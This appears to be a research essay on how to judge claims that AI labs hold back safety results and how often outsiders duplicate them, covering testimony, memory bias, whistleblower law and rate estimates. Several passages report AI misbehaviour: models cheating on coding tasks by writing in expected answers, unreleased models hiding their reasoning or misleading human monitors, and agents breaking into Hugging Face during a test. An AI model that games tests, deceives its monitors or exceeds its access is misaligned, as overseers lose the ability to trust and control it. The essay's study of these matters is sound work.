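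In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a new way of attacking ciphers. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in chosen places and tracks how the cipher changes those differences. Output differences that turn up more often than they should reveal information about the key. The method broke several ciphers easily but was barely practical against DES. Biham and Shamir's improved attack on the full cipher needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages. They also found that many small changes to the S-boxes would have made DES much weaker.

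Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994. The team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

Coppersmith was an interested witness speaking twenty years after the events, so his word alone would leave the case at "possible". But the government had published the design in 1975, and nobody could alter it afterwards. DES is also stronger against the attack he said its designers knew about than against linear cryptanalysis, another general attack, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. If the designers had merely been cautious or lucky, there would be no particular reason for the S-boxes to be so well adapted to the first attack.

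The design therefore shows that someone involved knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1975, but not who discovered it. By most accounts the NSA already knew of it, so IBM's engineers might have learned it from the agency. The evidence that they discovered it independently is still mostly testimony.

### Could a model carry the same kind of evidence?

Most claims about AI labs are supported by neither dated papers, like GCHQ's, nor a frozen design, like IBM's. A short reply on social media usually comes with no document. A commercial model changes often, each of its behaviours has many causes, and the public may lose access to it after a year or two.

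Sonnet 4.5 is a partial exception. If Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, it should do very well in similar situations and less well in others, which is what Kutasov and colleagues report. An outsider with access to the model could repeat the comparison between it and Opus 4.5. The result would support the statement about training, but less strongly than the S-boxes support Coppersmith's claim, because other differences between the two models might produce the same pattern.

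Inoculation prompting may leave a trace in the trained model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that giving an inoculated model its training instruction can bring back the behaviour that inoculation was meant to suppress. In tests of one version of the method, models gave misaligned answers 12 to 32 percent of the time when a user typed the instruction. In principle, an outsider could try likely instructions on Claude models released before and after October 2025 and look for a change in their behaviour.

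The same experiments show why this might fail. One task taught models to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. When a user typed the instruction, the open model Qwen cheated on 31.5 percent of problems before this training and 75.6 percent after inoculation, a difference an outsider would easily notice. But Gemma, another open model, cheated 96.9 percent of the time before training because it followed the instruction, and it cheated less after inoculation. The outsider would also have to guess the instruction. A lab could remove most of the trace with the paper's proposed method, which replaces the instruction with a special token that users can't type. On one task, this cut Qwen's rate of misaligned answers from 32 to 0.1 percent.

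### Letting someone look

Inspection avoids much of this guesswork, and labs have begun to allow it for other purposes. In both risk reports, Anthropic says it will show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions are appropriate. Those reviewers may well see unpublished results, but their job is to assess risk, and they read a finished report that the company wrote. To check a claim about an earlier result, they would need the underlying logs and permission to search them.

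METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set a stronger precedent in August 2026 when it published its investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test the month before. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and it almost certainly needed access to OpenAI's internal records to count them. An assessor of duplicated research would similarly want to reconstruct who knew what from dated messages. But METR was examining a few days of agent activity after a public incident, when OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate. Searching years of staff documents for the first appearance of an idea would take longer, and the lab would have less to gain from cooperating.

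Outsiders may gain further access to the labs. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Amodei presented this as a step towards pacing the development of frontier AI, which doesn't require deciding who reached a research result first. The pledges are only weeks old, and they won't provide evidence about any particular result until an evaluator has investigated it and reported the findings.

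An evaluator already working inside a lab could test the lab's claim with little extra work, if the terms of its access allowed it. The outside team would write down its central claim at a level of detail both sides accepted, and the evaluator would search the lab's records for it without relying on staff to pick the files. The evaluator could then publish only the stage the lab had reached and the date of the earliest record that supports this, so the lab would not have to reveal the record itself.

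## What staff testimony can and cannot establish

Outsiders can rarely search a lab's records, so most of what they know about its unpublished work comes from current and former staff. Some say in general terms that the lab has unpublished safety research, while others say it had a particular result by a particular date. The general statements are more common and often credible, but only the specific ones can serve as evidence in a case of suspected duplication.

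### General accounts of unpublished work

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, published his reflections on the company in July 2025. In a passage quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*, he wrote of its safety work that "most of the work which is done isn't published" and that OpenAI should release more. He had just said that the company took safety more seriously than its critics might guess, so he wasn't attacking it. But his view of the company was limited. Willison (2025) notes in *Reflections on OpenAI* that French-Owen spent just over a year there while the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000.

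French-Owen also said that most of the safety work he saw dealt with practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and hidden instructions that hijack a model. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both men could be right because they were describing different kinds of work. Someone studying deception in language models therefore can't infer from French-Owen's account that OpenAI is holding back results on deception.

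Gao warned that his experience might not be typical, as he was unusually willing to ignore pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance at OpenAI on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. The inquiry's author, then in the MATS training programme, also questioned unnamed former staff. One, a policy researcher, said getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, especially for work that described a problem without a solution. Another said the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

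The accounts from Anthropic are more favourable. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the same author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher there said that staff were "generally very free to publish things". The researcher said the main obstacle was time, so teams weighed how useful a result would be to others against the effort of writing it up. This is plausible, because Anthropic's interpretability team gives the same reason in its public notes. But both accounts come from people the company employed, and the first is almost three years old.

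The post expresses confidence that labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. It describes its survey of the labs as neither thorough nor balanced, and lists important safety work that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published.

The main source on DeepMind is an April 2025 Financial Times report. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described a stricter review process, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) carries an extract in which two people with knowledge of the matter said researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind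 is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly held back work that made its own models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

An embargo can cause duplication, because an outside team might spend six months on a question that a finished paper already answers. But the reported rule covers strategic papers, and many safety papers may not count as strategic. An assessor who finds a DeepMind paper that resembles an outside one shouldn't assume the DeepMind paper was finished six months before it was published.

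The newer testimony is more alarming but no more specific about research results. In November 2026 Axios cited more than two dozen sources on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, the sources said some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Outside researchers study the same behaviour, so one of them may well have repeated a lab's experiment. To find out, an assessor would need to know which experiment the lab ran, what it found and when.

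*On closed-door AI safety research* describes duplicated work as a likely consequence of keeping research internal. That is a reasonable inference, but the paper, like every other general account, doesn't identify a project that anyone duplicated. More accounts of this kind wouldn't identify one either, because a duplicate consists of two matching results and these accounts describe neither.

### How honest witnesses get it wrong

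An assessor can at least test a specific claim such as "we had it in October." False claims of this kind are probably more often honest mistakes than lies.

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British, on average, about a 34 percent chance of winning. Students who read the same passage but were told that the British had won put the chance at 57 percent. In a further experiment, the effect persisted even when students were asked to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

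Hindsight also changes what people remember about their own opinions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When later asked to recall these estimates, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The lab employee in the invented probe case may have suspected in October that fine-tuning would break the probes. After reading the academics' paper in March, he could sincerely remember having known it.

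The employee may also have the date wrong. People usually work out when something happened from other things they remember, and they make mistakes about events near the start or end of a period. About six months after Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980, Elizabeth Loftus and Wesley Marburger asked some people whether they had been victims of a crime in the past six months, and others whether they had been victims since the eruption. Fewer people reported crimes when the question mentioned the eruption, probably because it helped them leave out older events. In the probe case, the academics made their finding between September 10 and November 20, so an error of a few weeks in the employee's memory could change who appears to have come first.

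Loyalty and grievance affect which memories people choose to share. Current employees often own shares in the lab and take pride in its work, while former employees may have left angry or joined a competitor. But an assessor shouldn't dismiss someone merely for having left. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, gave more freedom to publish as one reason for going, yet still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that the economist Tom Cunningham was harsher, writing in an internal farewell that OpenAI's economic research team was starting to act like the company's propaganda arm. An assessor should take his complaint seriously, but can't compare it with an outside paper to check for duplicated work.

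A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. If an employee says "we saw one probe fail, but we never tested it properly", he is giving up most of the credit. An assessor should believe that admission more readily than a claim that the lab understood everything.

Several witnesses may also be repeating one source. Fortune, The Next Web, Slashdot, Sherwood News and the closed-door inquiry all rely on the Financial Times for their descriptions of DeepMind's publication rules, so they count as one source. Similarly, three colleagues at a lab who remember a result from October may all have heard about it from the same person, perhaps after the outside paper appeared.

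Witnesses can influence one another without noticing. In an experiment that Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan published in 2003, pairs of people watched different videos of the same event, believing the videos were identical. Each video showed some details that the other didn't. Of those who discussed the video with their partner, 71 percent later reported at least one detail that they could only have got from the conversation.

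People who have moved between labs may also remember a result correctly but attribute it to the wrong lab. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026) reports an estimate by the data firm Zeki that 25 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. The assessor should ask such staff which lab they mean by "we".

### What silence means

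An employee may say nothing about an outside paper because they have nothing to report or because they are not free to speak. Lab staff normally sign confidentiality agreements about what they learn at work, which would usually cover a result the lab has withheld. Some have also signed non-disparagement agreements, which restrict criticism of the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements that banned both criticism and any mention of the ban, with their vested shares at stake. OpenAI later said it would not enforce them.

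A commenter on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* pointed out that when such agreements prevent informed people from speaking, the absence of complaints is weaker evidence that there is nothing to complain about. The same is true of withheld results. If no one at a lab claims to have anticipated a paper, that is only slight evidence that nobody there did.

Talking to outsiders seemed riskier after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The three deny sharing confidential information. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive material. It also says the decisions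 "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Outsiders can't settle that dispute from the public statements, but the firings may discourage potential witnesses whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that people still at OpenAI had not commented. Their silence doesn't show whether they agree with the company, fear for their jobs or know nothing about the case.

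The case also shows that informal contact can leave no record. Some of the researchers had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Korbak calls this normal security practice, but if the two sides later published similar results, an assessor could not use the messages to work out who told whom what.

In the summer, Greenblatt drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI discussion channel with about two dozen members, and by August he and others at the company had written a similar proposal. Balesni's account shows that the OpenAI group had access to Greenblatt's draft first. Without that account, someone comparing the two documents might think the lab and the outsider had reached the same idea separately. One credible account of contact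 can be enough to rule out independence, but staff can't prove independence by saying they remember no contact, even if many of them say so.

Some researchers publish statements to make their silence easier to interpret. On his Alignment Forum profile, Tan (2026), who led one of the inoculation prompting papers, writes, "I have not signed any contracts that I can't talk about". He dates the statement July 1, 2026 and promises to renew it as long as it remains true, next on January 1, 2027. If he signed a secret contract in the meantime, he could let the statement lapse without revealing what he had signed.

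The statement means that no secret contract explains anything Tan left out about his contacts with Anthropic before July. He may still be unable to discuss everything, because he may have signed ordinary confidentiality agreements whose existence he can mention. The statement's main practical value is that an assessor can ask him about those agreements. If he doesn't renew the statement in January, he may have signed a secret contract or simply forgotten.

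### Would whistleblower law protect the disclosure?

Suppose an employee at the invented lab had wanted to tell the academics in October that their probes would fail. The most relevant law is California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees who report violations of the act. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk even if no rule has been broken.

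Few research results would qualify. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OnLabor's *The fight to protect AI whistleblowers* explains that it must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A failed probe might count if the lab relied on it to stop a dangerous model from escaping. The employee might also be able to report a violation if the lab had made misleading public claims about the probe. A disclosure would not be protected just because it saved three academics five months of work.

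Even a qualifying report would have to go to the right recipients. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* lists regulators, the state's Attorney General and the company's own management, which leaves out a message to the academics or a reply on social media. The bill's text, as hosted by the law firm Sidley, also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so an assessor couldn't request them later.

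SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to cancel its whistleblower protections, so a confidentiality agreement can't block a qualifying report. But the law leaves out many people who might know about a withheld result. Early drafts covered contractors, but the final version does not, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

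Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes a gap in federal protection and urges Congress to pass Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. That bill also covers dangers and violations, so it would do little for an employee whose only concern was duplicated research. In most cases, an employee needs the lab's permission to confirm a result the lab has held back.

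### How to interview the people involved

To limit these errors, an assessor who has found willing witnesses should write down the outside paper's central claim before interviewing anyone, and look for staff who may not have read the paper. The employee who replied to the paper in public already knows what it claims, so his colleagues may be more useful.

1. Interview each person separately, and ask them not to compare notes until everyone has finished.
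2. Ask which subjects they can't discuss. Record "I can't say" separately from "no", and don't press for confidential details.
3. Start with the general subject, such as what the team learned about probes that year, and ask for results and dates before naming the paper. Include a subject on which nobody has claimed an earlier result, to see whether the witness claims one anyway.
4. Tie each date to a landmark, such as a model release or a conference. Ask for the earliest and latest dates that the witness thinks possible.
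5. Ask what record exists, who made it and when, even if its contents are secret.
6. Ask who else knew, and how each person found out. Include people outside the lab.
7. Name the paper last, and ask how its findings differ from the lab's. Then ask whether anyone had expected the opposite result, and why.

The last question draws on experiments that Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1977. People who had heard the outcome of a scientific study were too confident that a repeat would give the same result. Asking them how they would have explained the opposite outcome reduced this overconfidence. A witness who remembers colleagues arguing that the probes would survive is also more likely to be remembering a real test than a hunch.

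Suppose the employee in the invented case names two colleagues. The first hasn't seen the paper. Without prompting, she describes probes failing on four fine-tuned models, places the tests just before a conference in late October, and mentions a memo that a university collaborator read that week. The second remembers the result clearly but learned of it from the employee after the paper came out, so his account doesn't help establish when the tests were run. The assessor should contact the collaborator next.

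Without the collaborator, the case is possible at best, however many colleagues agree, because the only evidence for the result's date is testimony from people at the lab. It could become probable if he independently remembers reading the memo in October and has no share in the credit. An outside evaluator working inside the lab could provide similar support. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, the evaluation nonprofit, "employee-like access", although employees are not supposed to share some categories of information, including model architectures. METR's staff might therefore see a held result when it was new, but they would need the lab's permission to talk about it.

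No amount of testimony makes a case established, because that grade requires dated material from both sides.

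## Estimating how often duplication happens

Even a well-documented case doesn't show how common duplication is. Estimating a rate means starting from a list of results and checking how many have a twin, a matching result that another group reached independently. Outsiders have no list of the results that labs are holding, so any estimate for AI safety has to rely on figures from fields where researchers could count twins. Those figures range from 0.02 to 63 percent, mostly because the studies counted different things.

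### What the measured rates count

The highest figure comes from the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. He asked whether another scientist had ever "anticipated" them by publishing their discovery first. According to Clancy, 63 percent said this had happened at least once, and 16 percent more than once. These are rates per career, so they depend on how much a scientist publishes. Hagstrom's paper, *Competition in Science* (1974), reports that scientists who published a lot and were often cited were more likely to have been anticipated.

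Only 1.2 percent said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through, which makes the risk over a whole project about 2.5 percent. The two figures are compatible, because a scientist who ran a 2.5 percent risk on every project would have a 63 percent chance of losing at least one discovery after about 39 projects.

Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves whether a rival's paper contained their discovery. Hill and Stein could check this independently, because the Protein Data Bank records each finished structure before rivals can see it. They report that rivals scooped 2.9 percent of deposits between 1999 and 2017. When they count the winning teams as well as the losing ones, 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent, took part in a race. The 5 percent figure is the better comparison for a lab that wants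 to know how many of its results an outsider also reached, regardless of who was first.

Hill and Stein's rules exclude many overlaps. They drop races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart, so a joint release like that of the inoculation prompting papers would not count. Their main figures also leave out teams that had collected their data but not deposited a structure when the rival's appeared. In a separate comparison, limited to projects with usable dates, they found 1,778 teams scooped at this stage and 979 scooped after depositing. The 1,778 teams could see the rival's result before they finished, but they had already started on the same problem. A count limited to work finished before the rival's result appeared misses them.

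The rate also depends on how alike two structures have to be to count as duplicates. Hill and Stein (2024) accept proteins whose sequences are only 50 percent similar, partly to have more races to study. In their online appendix, they defend this by showing that the titles of competing papers are about as similar at the 50 percent threshold as at 100 percent. In about a third of the races, at least one structure had several components, so the losing team may have lost only part of its discovery.

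Painter and colleagues used a looser measure of duplication. According to Clancy, they searched papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical words that were new to the field and that later authors kept using. Of 3,488 such words, 197, or 5.6 percent, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high, because one author may have written several of the papers. Two papers can also share a new word without sharing a result, since two authors can borrow the same term from genetics and use it to say different things.

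Patents give the lowest rate. Until 2013 the American patent office could open a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions with about 6.3 million patents from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02 percent. An invention enters this count only if both groups apply for a patent and the dispute reaches a decision. Rejected applications suggest a much higher rate. When examiners rejected applications for lack of novelty between 2008 and 2017, they cited about 14 percent of a sample of 1.4 million older patents. Clancy estimates that at most 8 percent of patents faced a later application so similar that it failed altogether, which is up to 400 times the interference rate. Some of those later applicants had probably copied.

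| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Scientists who had ever lost a discovery to a rival | 63% |
| Hagstrom | Scientists who had already lost their current one | 1.2% |
| Hill and Stein | Finished structures that a rival released first | 2.9% |
| Hill and Stein | Finished structures in a race, winners included | About 5% |
| Painter and colleagues | New keywords that several papers introduced in one year | 5.6% |
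| Patent interferences | Patents in a formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |
| Patent rejections | Patents that someone reinvented within about a decade | At most 8% |

The rates to borrow are those per project, which lie between about 2 and 6 percent. Researchers' own impressions are a poor substitute. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance that a rival would scoop it before publication. Their average answer was 27 percent, but the rate was 8.1 percent in the part of the archive most like that scenario. Hill and Stein acknowledge that the biologists may have been counting looser kinds of overlap, and AI researchers who say that duplication happens "all the time" may be doing the same.

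### Why important problems attract more rivals

The 8.1 percent is nearly three times the rate for the whole archive because it comes from races in which at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. More teams work on a problem when they expect the answer to matter. In related work that Clancy summarises, Hill and Stein predicted how often papers would cite each structure, using only what scientists knew before they began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citation counts attracted more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the typical group.

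Papers from races also received more citations, about 26 over five years compared with 17 for other papers. This comparison is less convincing than the predictions because a race in Hill and Stein's data is always over a new structure, while the other papers include follow-ups to structures somebody had already solved.

An average rate can therefore mislead in both directions. It is too low for the question everyone is working on this year and too high for an obscure one. Historians of science used to describe the whole range with a single simple model, which Merton's work on multiple discoveries helped to inspire. In this model many groups work on every problem, and each has the same small chance of solving it. The number of groups that succeed then follows a Poisson distribution:

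P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the average number of groups that solve each problem, and P(k) is the share of problems that exactly k groups solve. P(k) falls quickly as k rises, so problems that many groups solve separately should be extremely rare.

Discoveries with four or more independent discoverers are rare, but more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. Merton's list of 264 multiple discoveries has 179 cases with two discoverers and 51 with three. The Poisson distribution that fits those two numbers has a λ of about 0.85 and predicts 11 cases with four discoverers and 2 with five or more, but the list has 17 of each.

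Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in three other datasets: a larger historical list of 1,434 cases, Hill and Stein's protein data, and a set they built from highly cited papers that had largely replaced an earlier work in later authors' reference lists. In that set, they treated papers that replaced the same work as multiples. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both reformulated a famous result by Kurt Gödel. The protein data are the most persuasive of the four because the archive contains every deposit, whether or not anyone noticed it. A history book is more likely to include a discovery with nine claimants than one with two, which could produce a long tail by itself.

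Li and colleagues conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent events. That conclusion calls for caution because a long tail has at least two possible causes. Groups may influence each other, or they may work separately but crowd into the same few problems. The DNA example in their paper shows how hard these are to distinguish. They say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix in 1953, but James Watson and Francis Crick had used unpublished data from Franklin's laboratory. The two pairs' papers are multiples by Li and colleagues' definition, but they would not count as duplication here.

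Crowding alone can greatly change how many results are duplicated. Suppose a lab has 100 results and outside groups independently reproduce them 20 times in total. If each result is equally likely to be reproduced, about 18 will be reproduced at least once and almost none three or more times. If the outside groups all work on the same ten problems, only about 9 results will be reproduced, but 3 of those will be reproduced at least three times. The total number of reproductions is the same, but a researcher on one of the ten popular problems now has an 88 percent risk of being duplicated, while everyone else has none.

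The rush to explain emergent misalignment suggests that AI safety is probably more like the second case. An assessor estimating how likely a particular result was to be duplicated should count the groups publishing on that problem rather than use a rate for the whole field.

### Secret software flaws that others find later

The fields discussed so far mostly involve people who intended to publish or patent their findings. Software security has a closer match to a held result. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker of a program doesn't yet know about. Intelligence agencies, and companies that sell to them, stockpile zero-days for breaking into computers, and a stockpile loses value when someone else finds one of its flaws and reports it.

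Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND obtained data on just over 200 zero-day software flaws from one private group and checked which ones other people had since disclosed. In their 2017 report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they reported that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a typical year. The share was under 1 percent over 90 days and about 40 percent over all fourteen years of the data.

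The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate in *Taking Stock*. They examined records of more than 4,300 flaws reported in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system, and counted how often a second person was recorded reporting the same flaw. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws had more than one discoverer within a year.

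The two estimates differ partly because they cover different flaws. People who build break-in tools want flaws that will last, so they have reason to prefer ones that others are unlikely to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied reported flaws, many of them in products with bug bounty programmes. Bounty hunters often run similar tools on the same newly released code, so they tend to find the same flaws in the same weeks.

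They also differ in what they can detect. Ablon and Bogart could see a match only if the other finder's discovery became public. If a foreign intelligence agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret, the 5.7 percent would not include that match. A software company's records include every report it receives, even ones it never publishes. But most people stop reporting a flaw once the company has repaired it, so the records miss anyone who would have found it later.

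A lab's unpublished results resemble the RAND stockpile in that a duplicate comes to light only when an outside group publishes. But many of these results are unpublished because nobody had time to write them up, and labs don't usually hold results back on the assumption that nobody else will find them. Some of those that nobody wrote up concern popular problems that outside groups are also working on, so the RAND rate could easily be too low for unpublished lab results. The higher rate applies when many people are paid to search the same code, and few safety problems attract that much paid effort.

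### From disclosed results to held ones

To turn a rate into a number of cases, an assessor needs to know how many results the labs have. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. An earlier version left out relevant papers because of a fault in the code, so assessors should use the corrected version of September 25, 2024.

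The count ends more than two years ago, so it is now a historical baseline. Delaney and colleagues published their code and list of papers, so someone could extend it to the present. The count also leaves out research the companies shared in other forms, such as Anthropic's informal interpretability notes. It counts papers rather than individual results, although a paper can contain several results.

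The following calculation is purely illustrative. Suppose an assessor compared each of the 80 papers with outside work and found that 8 had an outside twin. Suppose also that the three labs held another 40 results from the same period. If the held results had twins at the same rate as the disclosed ones, the number of hidden duplicates would be:

40 × 8 / 80 = 4

Only the 80 is a real figure. Nobody has checked those papers for duplicates in this way, and the 40 could be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows how the estimate changes with both inputs.

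| Held results | 2 of 80 papers have twins | 8 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 160 | 4 | 16 | 32 |

The rate of 2 in 80 is close to Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent, and 16 in 80 matches the top of the range for reported software flaws. The results run from almost no duplicates to 32, and none of the inputs in the table is absurd. Checking the 80 papers would narrow the range of columns only somewhat, because even if the papers were a random sample of the labs' work, finding 8 twins would be consistent with a true rate from about 5 to 19 percent. No public information would narrow the range of rows.

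The calculation also assumes that held results are just like disclosed ones, and there are good reasons to doubt this. The most important is time. Once a lab publishes a result, other researchers can read it and work on something else, so the result has only the months before publication in which to acquire an independent twin. A held result stays open to rediscovery for as long as the lab holds it. If the yearly risk is p and the lab holds the result for t years, the chance that at least one outsider reaches it is:

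1 − (1 − p)^t

If a result has a 10 percent chance of being duplicated each year, its chance of being duplicated within three years is 27 percent, and about 11 of the 40 held results would be duplicated rather than 4. At RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year, about 6 would be.

The risk of duplication may change over time, however. An experiment on a model that only the lab can use has almost no chance of being duplicated at first. The chance rises when outsiders get access to a similar model, and it may fall again when the field loses interest in the question.

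Labs also choose which results to publish. If staff hear that an outside group is close to the same finding, they may hurry to publish, which would give the disclosed papers an unusually large share of twins. Or they may drop the write-up because an outside paper has made it unnecessary, which would leave the twins among the held results. Hill and Stein found that scooped structures were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but those were finished projects by scientists who mostly needed publications for their careers. A lab engineer with a product to ship has less reason to write up a result that somebody else has already published.

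The research topics differ too. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish. They think it is safer to withhold some work on defending models against attack, because attackers could learn from it. They also note that academics are well placed to study interpretability, since it doesn't require the largest models. If most of the 8 twins were in interpretability and most of the 40 held results were about defences, the duplication rate in one area would be a poor guide to the rate in the other.

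Some areas have no disclosed rate to use in an estimate. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three labs on making AI systems less dangerous even if they are misaligned, or on risks from several AI systems interacting, although outside researchers were already exploring both. The labs may have been doing nothing in these areas, or they may have had results they didn't publish, and an extrapolation from the 80 papers would be the same in either case.

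An assessor can deal with some of this by estimating each subject separately and multiplying each estimate by a factor for how much more or less likely a held result is to have a duplicate. A factor of one half lowers the original answer of 4 to 2, and a factor of three raises it to 12. The factors would still be guesses, but another person could see and dispute each one.

### Counting what nobody has seen

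Ecologists have a method for estimating the size of a population they can't count directly, called capture-recapture. To find out how many fish live in a lake, they catch 100, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 and find that 10 have marks. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, then the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the lake, which must hold around 500. In general:

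N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two catches are n₁ and n₂, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated population.

The capture-recapture formula assumes that a lab and outside researchers draw from the same pool of possible findings. If a lab has found 95 results, outsiders have found 95, and 27 are the same, the formula gives a total of about 334 possible findings. An assessor who accepts this assumption might conclude that the field is small and that the lab already knows nearly a third of it, so an outsider who starts a new project has a high risk of repeating something.

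The formula works only if being in the first catch doesn't change a fish's chance of being in the second. This isn't true of research results, because both sides go after the same problems. Suppose there are 1,000 findings to be made. Of these, 100 concern popular problems, and each side finds half of them. The other 900 are obscure, and each side finds one in twenty. Each side then has 50 popular results and 45 obscure ones, for a total of 95. They will share about 25 of the popular results and 2 of the obscure ones, for a total of 27. The formula then gives an estimate of 334 findings, about a third of the true number.

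The groups in this example have not copied or even heard of each other, so they count as independent for grading a case, but their choices of problem are not statistically independent. Contact between them would usually increase the error by adding shared results. If outsiders deliberately avoided subjects they knew a lab was working on, however, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high.

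Estimating the popular and obscure problems separately removes the error in this example. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 25, or 100, for the popular group and roughly 900 for the obscure one. But real problems don't divide so neatly, and the estimate for the obscure group would depend on two matches, so one more or one fewer would change it by hundreds.

Capture-recapture is more useful for estimating how many duplicates have escaped notice. The two catches are then two methods of finding duplicates. Suppose interviews with staff turn up 12 outside papers whose results a lab already had, and an evaluator's search of the lab's records turns up 10. If 4 papers are on both lists, the formula gives a total of 30. The two methods have found 18 different papers, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

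The same problem arises here, since staff are most likely to remember the most discussed outside papers, and an evaluator will probably search for those first. The two methods therefore tend to find the same cases, so the estimate of 12 is probably too low. To reduce the error, the evaluator could draw outside papers at random from a list of everything published on the subject, including those that hardly anyone has cited, and search the lab's records for each.

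## Estimating the wasted effort

Even an exact count of duplicates would not measure the wasted work, because one duplicate may have taken three people six months and another a single afternoon.

Avoidable effort is work the later group would have put into something else had it known. To estimate it, an assessor compares what happened with what would have happened if the lab had disclosed its result as soon as it could. Work the group did before that date doesn't count, because no disclosure could have saved it. Nor does work by people who would have carried on regardless, or work that kept its value. This gives a formula:

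avoidable effort = M × p × c × s

M is the number of person-months (one person working full-time for a month) that the group spent after the lab could have disclosed its result, and p is the probability that the results match and the group did not know of the lab's result. The variable c is the probability that the group would have changed course on hearing of it, and s is the share of the work that has no remaining value. If an outside team had the result first and a lab repeated it, the same formula applies with the roles reversed.

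The assessor should estimate c only for groups whose results match, and s only for groups that would have changed course. The latter probably saw the least value in a second version, so s is likely higher for them than for duplicated work in general.

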